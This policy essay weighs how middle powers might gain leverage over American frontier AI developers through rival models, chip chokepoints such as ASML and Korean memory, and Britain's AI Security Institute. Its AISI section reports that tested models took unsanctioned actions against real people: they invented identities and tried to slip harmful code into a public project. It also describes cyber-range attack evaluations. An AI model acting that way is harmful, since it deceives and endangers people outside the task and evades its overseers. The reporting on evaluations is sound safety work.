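The US government could block a rival model by restricting exports of Nvidia's chips. Leicht sees little chance that an administration worried enough to control frontier models would freely sell allies the chips to build them. His main hope is Nvidia, which wants a wide range of customers and has more influence with this administration than Anthropic does. Members could also threaten to withhold supplies that American chip production needs, but then they couldn't use those supplies to bargain for access to American models.

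Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, are harder to replace at the start. Leicht says they already do much of the work inside the leading companies. Without them, the coalition's expensive researchers would work much more slowly than their competitors. The gap could widen, because American developers would use their own best agents to build the next generation. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models. Leicht hopes that OpenAI might sell access instead, and that within about 18 months the project could rely on its own agents.

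Recruiting staff from American companies would also bring in those companies' methods. Leicht calls this "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage" and thinks it is why a newcomer would not have to start from nothing. He expects it to work less well over time, as companies share fewer secrets with their staff and leave more of the work to AI.

Leicht expects the Americans to tolerate the project because they will think they are ahead and dismiss it. He suggests signing an attractive deal for coding agents before the US government notices that the project might succeed. The project would therefore have to seem nearly worthless to the US while it is being built, even though it can only give the coalition influence once the US values it. The coalition would also have to persuade its own parliaments to spend an average of $125 billion a year on something historic, which seems hard to do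 without alarming Washington. Even if the project succeeded, the company would still need Nvidia's next generation of chips, or a replacement for them.

### What Canada and Europe have funded

Cohere, which Gomez runs, comes closest to a joint venture of this kind. On October 29, Cohere (2026) announced the first part of a funding round in which it hopes to raise up to C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. The Canadian government will invest up to C$1.6 billion, or about US$1.1 billion according to The Standard (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney made the announcement while hosting a summit with the EU.

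Ottawa will pay in stages, as Cohere meets certain milestones. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, declined to give the commercial terms but said that "jobs and revenue targets are key," according to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*. Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere* lists commitments that include at least 1,000 technical jobs, C$1.7 billion of spending on computing infrastructure by 2030, and a headquarters in Canada. None of these commitments requires Cohere to match the American models. BetaKit's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment* (2026) reports that some Canadian experts have criticised the undisclosed terms and asked whether the government should pick winners at all. The government had already committed up to C$240 million to a C$725 million computing project at the company,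 according to the Government of Canada (2025).

Cohere is also merging with Aleph Alpha, a German developer. When it announced the plan in April, Cohere promised to combine the two companies' engineers and computing resources to build frontier models faster. Schwarz Group, a German retailer that owns much of Aleph Alpha, committed €500 million to the funding round. In September, the two companies signed a definitive agreement to form a company of more than 1,000 people, subject to regulators' approval (Cohere and Aleph Alpha, 2026). The combined company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026). At the end of October, BetaKit described the merger as still in its final stages.

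France's Mistral raised €3 billion in September at a valuation of over €21 billion, according to *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (The Straits Times, 2026; the headline is in Singapore dollars). Samsung led the round, and one of the co-leaders was the Scaleup Europe Fund. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) identifies the fund as the European Commission's, so Mistral has some public backing too. Including the earlier rounds listed by Orrick (2026), a law firm that advised on them, Mistral has raised about €5.8 billion in equity since 2023. It also borrowed $830 million this year for a data centre near Paris, which will use Nvidia chips.

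The table compares these sums with Leicht's project, which would spend about $340 million a day on average.

| Funding | Amount | Approximate US dollars | Days of Leicht's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's investment in Cohere | up to C$1.6 billion | 1.1 billion | 3 |
| Cohere's whole round, if it meets its target | C$7 billion | 4.8 billion | 14 |
| Mistral's equity since 2023 | €5.8 billion | 6.7 billion | 20 |
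| The EU's AI Gigafactories | €20 billion | 23 billion | 68 |

The gap in computing power is just as wide. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* says that the company trained its Large 3 model on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, a generation older than Blackwell. Leicht's project would have 3 million chips, 1,000 times as many, but this comparison overstates the gap because his figure covers everything a developer does over four years and Mistral's covers the training of one model. The EU's Gigafactories are each to hold up to 100,000 advanced chips, according to ECFR, so at least 30 would be needed to match Leicht's total. Companies can also outspend a government in its own country. Meta has committed C$13 billion to a single data centre in Alberta, while the Canadian government has committed C$2 billion to computing, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026).

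New investment has made part of Leicht's plan more expensive. Mistral and Cohere are together worth about $49 billion at their latest valuations, so the $25 billion he budgets for existing companies would now buy about half of the two and leave nothing for the rest of the sector.

These companies are pursuing a different goal from Leicht's, so they have not failed at his plan. Goldman (2026), in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, writes that Cohere has struggled to keep pace with the American leaders and that middle powers mainly want to avoid being left out of the race. Cohere concentrates on governments and regulated industries such as banking, where control over data can matter more than having the best model. Mistral expects its annual recurring revenue to pass $1 billion this year. Both may do well as businesses, but if a few months' lead becomes decisive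 and only Americans have it, as Leicht fears, their customers would still lack the best systems.

### What a finished model would buy

The most direct benefit would be autonomy. If the coalition's hospitals and armies already ran on its own frontier model, an order like the one in June would do them much less harm. Backers of sovereign AI mostly argue along these lines, even when they have a less ambitious model in mind. The Canadian government, in a press release quoted by Global News, promises businesses and public bodies "more choice" in how they adopt AI and greater control over sensitive information. In Montreal, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, warned that decisions taken elsewhere could put European businesses and essential services at risk. Mistral's Arthur Mensch says that customers want to be certain of getting better models in a year's time, and he argues in Mint's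 *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet* that his company can guarantee this only by continuing to train its own. Mistral could meet that guarantee by improving steadily, even if it never caught up with Anthropic.

A finished model could also help its owners get better terms for using American models. ECFR's emphasis on guaranteed access suggests this, and ECFR adds that an alternative to American and Chinese AI would give poorer countries more bargaining power. A true frontier model might make a threat to walk away believable, whereas today's alternatives may not be good enough. But the better the coalition's model is, the less the coalition needs access to American ones. The case for the project therefore has to rest on its value as insurance, with better terms as a welcome by-product.

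Few proponents explain how a rival model would give its backers a say in what the leading developer builds. In BetaKit's *Cohere deal won't be last time feds take stake in Canadian tech*, Solomon says the government's investment in Cohere gives Canadians "a seat at the table to control and build this technology". Being a Cohere shareholder will give the government no vote at Anthropic. ECFR hopes for a seat at the wider "AI table", but says cooperation on governance could come "eventually", because most prospective members are more interested in innovation. Leicht comes closest to explaining how such influence would work when he describes the alternative to his project. He hopes useful contributions from middle powers might persuade Washington to reconsider how American AI could serve its allies.

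If the leading developers wanted to slow down or adopt costly safety measures together, they would need the agreement of everyone else at the frontier, since a developer that refused could overtake them. A coalition with a frontier model could therefore set conditions for joining, which would give it something like a veto over the agreement, though not over American development in general. But American developers might respond to a new competitor by speeding up, and a coalition that had just spent $500 billion on catching up might be reluctant to slow down. Even if the project began in January 2027 and went well, it would probably not have a frontier model until early 2029, and until then the coalition's refusal to slow down would not threaten anyone's lead.

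## The case for holding supplies the leader needs

Several of the countries Leicht would recruit already sell things that American AI companies cannot do without, and could use those supplies to bargain before 2029. When Washington was pressing the Netherlands in November 2022 to restrict its exports of chipmaking machines, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, replied that the United States could not simply impose this, "because the Americans need us too".

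On this view, a leader listens to anyone who can stop its work, whether or not they have a model. Winter-Levy and his co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment think a chokepoint is worth having in almost any future. They think it helps most in a future they call "Chokepoint World", where the United States has both the motive and the means to ration its best systems. There is some evidence from the Netherlands on the separate question of whether the owner of a chokepoint could use it.

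### The steps in making an AI chip

An AI chip starts as a design, usually from an American company such as Nvidia. A factory prints the design onto a silicon wafer in many layers, and the finished processor goes into a package with stacks of fast memory.

Printing the smallest features on a chip requires light of a very short wavelength. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines use light at 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The Dutch company ASML makes every EUV machine in the world. It had built 340 by this summer, 26 of them out of service, according to *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*, an Economist article reprinted in Hindustan Times. The Dutch government licenses their export, and American law also applies to them.

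China's efforts give some idea of how long a substitute would take to build. A Chinese team that included former ASML engineers finished a prototype in 2025, and the government wants it to produce working chips by 2028. Mint's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports that most experts think a working machine could be a decade away. The United States might need less time because American factories already build one of the hardest parts.

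That part is the light source. Dylan, who led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute and writes under his first name, explains how it works in *Challenges to Chokepoints*. A laser hits droplets of tin 50,000 times a second and heats them to 220,000 degrees Celsius, and they give off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so mirrors have to guide it through a vacuum. The mirrors have hundreds of layers, each a few nanometres thick, and only Zeiss, a German company, makes them. Another German firm, Trumpf, supplies the laser. Germany could therefore stop ASML's production too. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long it would take to replace Zeiss.

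TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced chips. Estimates from early in the decade gave Taiwan about 90% of the most advanced production, though new factories in Arizona have probably reduced that share. Samsung is the main alternative outside the United States. A new factory takes years to build and longer to run well. Taiwan has its own export controls, but it is badly placed to threaten Washington with them because it depends on American weapons for its defence.

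High-bandwidth memory (HBM) feeds data to the processor. SK Hynix had 58% of the market in the first quarter of 2026, and Samsung and the American company Micron had 21% each, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Financial Express' *The $720 billion AI memory bet*. The South Korean government can restrict exports by SK Hynix and Samsung. The United States has a domestic substitute in Micron, but Micron would have to grow almost fivefold to replace the Korean share. South Korea's president wants his country's memory production to double in five years, which suggests that even an ambitious expansion is slow.

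Japanese companies dominate the supply of several specialised chemicals that chip factories use, and the Japanese government licenses their export. These chemicals are probably easier to replace. In 2019, Japan tightened licensing for three of them going to South Korea during a dispute over wartime labour. The Korean government and its chipmakers funded domestic production and found other sources, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

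An embargo would take effect at very different speeds depending on the product. ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year. If it stopped deliveries, the 314 machines in service would keep working, and the world would lose the roughly 22% that another year's output would have added to them. Withdrawing the ASML engineers who maintain the machines would do damage sooner. An embargo on high-bandwidth memory would be faster still, because every new AI processor needs its own.

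An embargo might also hurt potential allies. ASML's largest customer is TSMC, and the Korean memory makers need its machines too. To deprive Nvidia of chips, the Dutch would have to stop supplying Taiwan, and they might harm two or three of these allies before US officials noticed a shortage.

### Three things to ask for

The most ambitious bargain exchanges chips for guaranteed access to frontier AI. Davidson, in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, expects American companies to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He advises middle powers against building their own frontier models and argues that they should instead insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. In return, they would keep supplying chips and support the United States against China.

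Davidson thinks this leverage needs a credible alternative to the United States, and the only one he can see is China. If Washington refused access and Beijing offered it, the middle powers would sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. He concedes that this is far outside what politicians would currently consider.

The threat also has practical problems. European governments are becoming more hostile to China, so Washington may doubt they would carry out the threat. China would also pay less for Korean memory if it could make its own, and The Korea Times' *What China's HBM catch-up should teach Korea* (2026) reports that the Chinese company CXMT is catching up faster than many in Seoul expected. The United States has also punished an ally's company for this kind of trade before. In 1987, after a Toshiba subsidiary sold advanced equipment to the Soviet Union, the Senate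 voted to bar Toshiba's products from the American market for at least two years. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned within hours, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026).

guywj's reply to Leicht's essay, in *The Future's Not Set*, also aims at access but relies more on the number of countries taking part. Middle powers would pool what they control, including Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese chip equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy. One country's chokepoint is fragile, but a group would have more ways to respond to American pressure. guywj admits that Washington could break up the coalition one member at a time, but notes that it could do the same to Leicht's $500 billion project. Trying the cheaper coalition first would show whether the members can stay together, and they could later use its institutions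 to build a model.

Leicht himself would ask for much less, only that the United States let existing chip sales continue. His "coercion shield" protects the frontier project described earlier. If Washington blocked sales of American chips to the project, the coalition would restrict supplies of EUV machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries had joined, memory. Leicht also aims the threat at Nvidia, which would suffer from a shortage more directly than the government would. He hopes Nvidia would then argue the coalition's case in Washington.

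Leicht calls this "a highly risky bet", and it has become riskier since he wrote. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 after press reports about his personal relationships, including one with a customer's executive whom American officials suspected of passing information to Beijing. China's foreign ministry denied the allegation. In 2025, Huang had helped persuade the Trump administration to reverse its ban on chip sales to China. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, thinks he did so almost single-handedly. Nvidia is still one of the world's most valuable companies and wants foreign customers. But if Reiners is right, much of the company's influence was Huang's own, and his departure has helped supporters of tighter controls.

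### What ASML did for the Netherlands

From 2022 to 2024, the United States pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling its better DUV machines to China. Dylan interviewed former senior officials on both sides to find out whether ASML had strengthened the Dutch position. The Netherlands seemed the middle power most likely to have leverage from a chokepoint.

The Dutch seemed to do well at first. In October 2022, the United States restricted its own toolmakers, which a senior official described as a down payment to show allies that Americans would also bear costs. The American and Dutch governments reached a deal in January 2023, but the Dutch controls came only in June, and licences let ASML keep shipping for months afterwards. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

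The interviews suggest a different explanation. The two sides had agreed the timetable in advance, and the United States would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected the restrictions to slow Chinese chipmaking. When American officials noticed how many machines were going to China, they objected, and the Dutch revoked licences in January 2024. Several of the former officials regretted not pushing harder.

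US officials could have done so with the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or software. One official called it a "pistol on the table". They held back mainly because President Biden was committed to working with allies, and partly because they worried that foreign companies would design American parts out of their products. No former US official mentioned a fear of Dutch retaliation.

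This is fairly strong evidence that owning a chokepoint does not by itself make a leader cautious. It is weaker evidence about the effect of an open threat, because the Dutch never made one. The dispute was about sales to China, and nobody in The Hague proposed withholding machines from American buyers. The interviewees were also describing their own motives after the fact, and officials may not like to admit that a small ally worried them. Still, if goodwill towards allies protected the Dutch, they probably have less protection now.

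The Dutch had good reasons not to threaten an embargo. ASML makes its EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, which dates from an American research programme it joined in the 1990s. Its subsidiary Cymer builds the light source in San Diego, and ASML also has a large research site in Connecticut. If the US retaliated against a Dutch embargo, ASML might be unable to build the machines. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) adds that less than 1% of ASML's revenue of more than €32 billion came from Europe in 2025. Nearly all the customers it could lose are therefore outside Europe.

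ASML and the Dutch government also wanted different things. Dutch officials were surprised by how many machines ASML had sold to China in 2023. A state that wants to bargain with a private company's products must first control the company and then persuade it to accept the losses.

Dylan concludes that a middle power must meet three conditions to gain influence by controlling a supply the leader needs. The leader must be unable to replace the supply easily, losing it must hurt the leader more than withholding it hurts the supplier, and the supplier must be able to withstand retaliation for long enough to matter. ASML clearly meets the first condition and probably meets neither of the others.

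The MATCH Act, a US bill from April 2026, would go further. It would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. A Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

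Dutch diplomats and even the royal family lobbied against the bill, which looked unlikely to pass until the Huang affair, according to Reiners. On November 26 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop it. He said that if it passed, he would ask Washington not to enforce it and consider countermeasures with the EU, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. An EU countermeasure that affected EUV machines would be the first real test of the threat. So far, though, ASML has given Washington a reason to press the Dutch harder, and the Dutch are using the leverage it gives them to defend ASML's own sales.

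### Retaliation, replacement and time

The United States can respond to a dispute over chips through trade, finance or defence, and guywj cites this as the main reason ASML has produced almost no leverage. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* lists tariffs and reduced intelligence sharing among the likely responses to a rival AI project, and the United States could use the same measures against an embargo.

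The supplier may need its customer just as much. South Korea's chip exports seem to be spreading across more countries, but *Korea's chip exposure to US tech giants deepens* (Im, 2026) reports a Bank of Korea finding that they increasingly depend on the AI spending of American technology giants. A Korean embargo would first cut off the source of the country's own boom.

A threat also encourages the buyer to look for other suppliers, as South Korea did after 2019. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* therefore says supply leverage may be "a depreciating asset", perhaps usable only once. A single use could still be enough if it secured something lasting, and replacing EUV would take years even if the Americans started at once. But the coalition would have to choose carefully when to use it. Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* recommends keeping such leverage as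 a deterrent instead of using it routinely, though it does not seem to have deterred the former US officials in Dylan's study.

Fast AI progress makes timing harder. Davidson worries that the United States might accept chips for years and then break its promise once it has superintelligence and no longer needs allied help. He also considers a "software-only" explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors through better methods and run them on chips the developer already has. A supplier of new chips could do little to slow that. Its influence might return once further progress required more hardware, but by then the leader might have found other ways to get chips.

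This complicates Carnegie's finding that supply leverage is most valuable when progress is fast. Access would be worth more then, but the supplier would have less time to obtain it. An EUV embargo that takes two or three years to hurt the leader may be useless if the leader expects to be far ahead within a year. Withholding memory would be more useful, because a shortage would limit new computing power within months.

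### Making a bargain hard to revoke

Davidson suggests hosting data centres in return for guaranteed access. The developer would get electricity and space, and having some of its capacity abroad might strengthen its position against its own government. Chatham House cites the United Arab Emirates as a country that has bargained this way, with capital and energy. The UAE became the first international partner in Stargate, an American data centre programme, and got access to advanced models.

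Hosting the models would not by itself have helped a government in June, when Anthropic switched them off worldwide from the United States. Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) argues that whoever has legal authority over a company controls its model wherever it runs. A host government could seize the data center and still lack the right or the means to run the model.

A country that hosts a data centre does control its electricity. If a developer served many of its American customers from that centre, cutting off the host country would put the developer's own business at risk. The centre would have to be large. SK Telecom plans one in South Korea of up to 2 gigawatts, and losing it would hurt, since that is about a third of the capacity Leicht assumes for a major American developer. A developer that understood the danger could keep its important work at home. Hosts also take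 on physical risks. Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the UAE this year, according to *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026).

The economist Cristina Caffarra objects to the whole approach in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026). She argues that Europe would offer American companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks, then have to beg for access to models whose importance their promoters exaggerate. She expects this to deepen Europe's dependence. Her objection is strongest where the host pays at the start and gets only a promise, and weaker where the developer has to install expensive equipment that it cannot take home.

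Davidson's more extreme proposals are meant for a leader that no longer needs its suppliers. Allies could demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. Unlike an embargo, these would still work after the leader had all the chips it wanted. But the United States would have to accept them while it still needed the chips, and an enemy or an accident might set them off.

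Davidson also suggests that the United States could design its superintelligence to refuse to help crush middle powers, perhaps for two years at a time. To verify this, allies would have to establish that no American official could retrain or replace the system, a task he compares to predicting who would win a civil war. Both ideas would require the leader to give up far more than continued access would, so a coalition too weak to secure access is unlikely to get the leader to agree to either.

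### The record in 2025 and 2026

No middle power is known to have changed American AI policy in these two years by withholding chip supplies or threatening to. The June cut-off was an obvious occasion to try, but there is no sign that any government brought up lithography machines or memory chips. The US government lifted the restrictions after negotiating with Anthropic.

The closest case is China, though it is a rival of the United States rather than a weaker partner. In 2025, it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. That November, as part of a wider truce, Beijing suspended its latest rare earth controls, and Washington suspended for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The rule was not specifically about AI, but the deal suggests that a supply threat can change American technology policy if the supplier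 can survive the response. China comes much closer than the Netherlands to meeting Dylan's conditions.

South Korea has had the most success among middle powers, without making threats. In July, President Lee Jae-myung hosted a summit in San Francisco and announced $950 billion of AI deals. Business Day's *How South Korea’s $950bn AI push aims to solve the global shortage* (2026) reports that they included a partnership worth more than $500 billion between SK Group and Nvidia, which covers memory supplies and Nvidia chips for SK Telecom's data centre. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nearly $1 trillion in deals* describes the Nvidia agreement as a letter of intent, so the final sums may be smaller. Lee also met the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had urged SK to supply it directly, and Anthropic was regularly checking how many chips would be available.

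The companies clearly value Korean memory, and South Korea has used it to get computing power and the attention of their executives. Press accounts of the deals mention no guarantee of access to frontier models and no change in US export policy. It is unclear whether Seoul asked for either. South Korea may have been in a good position to ask while memory was scarce, but the factories it is now building will make memory easier to get.

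## The case for offering expertise the leader wants

Since 2023 Britain has offered American AI developers a team of specialists who examine new models before their public release. Britain has no memory factory or lithography company that these developers depend on, but a country can afford such a team even if it could never pay for a frontier model. A developer may welcome the team, since it finds faults the developer would want to know about. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which employs these specialists, is probably the best available test of whether such expertise brings influence. In September 2026, for the first time, AISI did not take part in the pre-release testing of a major Anthropic model. In October the British government announced that AISI was testing the latest generation again.

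### What Britain built from 2023

The government set up a taskforce with £100 million in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025, it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The new name suggested more attention to hackers and terrorists, but Kyle, the minister responsible, told Parliament in *Letter AI Security Institute* that some risks might come from the models themselves.

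AISI's main asset is its staff. It has drawn top technical people into government even though private companies pay more (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). It also has more money than other bodies of its kind. The American equivalent gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget (WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). AISI's budget is therefore around $80 million a year, which Leicht's proposed frontier project would spend in less than six hours. The British government's latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, but that money must also pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), and AISI's share is unclear.

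AISI's staff also write testing software. Other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use its framework, Inspect. Some of the Americans who might replace AISI therefore already have its tools, and Britain could not take them back in a dispute because Inspect is open source.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) receives unreleased models under voluntary agreements with the major developers. It has no legal power to demand one, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that changing this would take legislation. The arrangement seemed to work well until the autumn. On June 16, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was among the very few bodies that had been able to examine Mythos and Fable before their launch (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But AISI describes its work with developers and governments as a way to "affect how AI is developed",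 which would require a say in developers' decisions as well as access to their models.

### Why a developer might want it

AISI gives a developer skilled work paid for by British taxpayers. It also provides a second opinion that outsiders have some reason to believe, because AISI sells no models and does not depend on the developer for income. AISI can compare unreleased models from several companies, which the companies can't easily do themselves. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises AISI on its harder tests.

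Many of these tests take place on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones. The simulated attack has 32 steps, and the model completed all of them in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The network was small and weakly defended, so the result did not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

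AISI then built harder ranges with the NCSC's advice. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. On December 1, AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved it in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The range had no human defenders, and AISI tested the models without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. The NCSC therefore cautioned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

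AISI took five months to design, build and secure its Zero Energy test, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours (*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, The Jakarta Post, 2026). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the tests to last much longer. When tests become obsolete this quickly, developers have a reason to return to AISI for new ones with each generation of models. But if AISI can't build tests faster than companies make them obsolete, the companies may decide that they understand their models better than AISI does.

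### A test that reached real people

AISI's most widely reported finding of the summer came from a test that went wrong. From July 25 to July 28, AISI ran one exercise 122 times with seven frontier models to compare an old cyber range with a new one. The models had live internet access so they could find their own tools, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block misuse.

In 10 of the runs, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and tried to get harmful code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the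 incident within about an hour of discovering it.

The figures show that this behaviour can happen, but they give little indication of how often it would happen in ordinary use. They also don't establish that Mythos 5 is eight times as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to behave this way, since one run could produce several actions.

The episode could make a developer value AISI more or less. AISI saw models approach and deceive real people without being told to, which it had never observed before, and published the finding. But its own test had allowed the deception, and the reports embarrassed Anthropic in particular. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı* reports that Anthropic said the conditions did not reflect its normal products and opened an internal review. Publishing unwelcome results makes a tester more credible to the public but probably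 less attractive to the company that must give it access.

AISI later found a safer way to study the problem, which it used to test GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. Another AI system simulated everything Astra did and saw, so nothing could reach the outside world. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, with Astra's cyber classifiers off, the model attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 had.

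### Whether AISI has changed a decision

Testing gives the tester influence only if the developer changes something as a result. The clearest evidence of such changes concerns fixes to safeguards. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of their work with AISI and its American counterpart. Anthropic wrote that it redesigned part of the system instead of patching a single flaw, because the government testers had found such a general way around its protections. OpenAI wrote that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of them led to fixes.

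These cases count as influence because the companies would otherwise have left the flaws in place for longer. But the companies had asked for this kind of help, and a good private contractor might have got the same repairs. Persuading a developer to delay or restrict a model it wanted to release would be more impressive, but neither company's account describes AISI doing that.

The British government makes broader claims without giving examples. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer in March, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said that close work with industry and allies had "improved AI model security", but he did not name a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but they don't identify a safeguard or release that changed as a result.

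AISI's testing may have influenced OpenAI in 2026. In mid-November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards against risky cyber requests and extra security checks for customers who wanted wider access. It said that AISI had tested an earlier version, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports, but it did not say that AISI's results led to these changes. OpenAI had already restricted the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra in September, so it may have planned the new safeguards anyway.

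Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company would delay the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to make the model safer. Two days earlier, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had pressed him about the pace of progress in a call prompted partly by AISI's warnings. But Amodei had been urging a slower pace since September, and there is no evidence that the call changed his mind. A dated record of what AISI found, what the company had planned and what it then changed would settle such cases, but companies and governments rarely publish all of that.

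### Losing access in September

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and, for the first time, left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. The British government pointed out that AISI had recently tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

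In a letter that month to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, de Zoete wrote that "no organisations outside of the US" had access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave the same explanation. Mythos 5.1 was for organisations in Project Glasswing, so Anthropic must also have excluded the programme's foreign partners. This makes it less likely that the company was punishing AISI for its August report, but it also means that three years of testing had not earned AISI better access than those partners.

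On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Burnham had spent that week at the United Nations proposing a leading role for AISI in AI safety.

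The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. This reason was unrelated to the quality of AISI's work, so a better test suite would not have addressed it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a senior American official saying this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, either American testers finished with GPT-6 Astra before AISI saw it, or OpenAI received an exception. But the policy may have been newer than the official implied.

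It is unclear whether the White House or Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos 5.1. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* suggests that Anthropic was following the request, but none of these reports places the request before the launch. The June export controls had also given the company a reason to be careful with foreigners, even without new instructions.

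The table shows AISI's access in 2026. Some trade reports confuse Mythos Preview, from April, with Mythos 5, from June.

| Model | Release | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Before release |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June | Before release |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | None before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | Unclear |
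| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30 (restricted) | Testing by October 12 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | Before release |

### What the October announcement restored

On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after private lobbying by Narayan. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) called the restored access a big win for Britain. The next day, Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon".

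The only model Narayan named, Argon, is Google's, and the reported White House request concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example does not show that the White House had changed its mind. He did not list the other models, and The Indian Express pointed out that ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, which supports his account in OpenAI's case. AISI's December results included no Anthropic model, though it plans to try Zero Energy on models from other companies.

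Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1, the gap in access was 40 days, and it may have been longer if Narayan's announcement did not cover that model. Either period matters for a pre-release tester, because a company can launch a model and come to prefer another tester within weeks.

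The announcement is also consistent with the White House getting what it wanted. It had reportedly asked the companies to wait for an American review, not to exclude AISI permanently. If officials finished their review in early October and then allowed AISI access, Washington conceded very little. But if they agreed to let AISI start earlier than they had intended, Narayan won a real change. The Telegraph's account of lobbying favours the second explanation, but the terms are not public.

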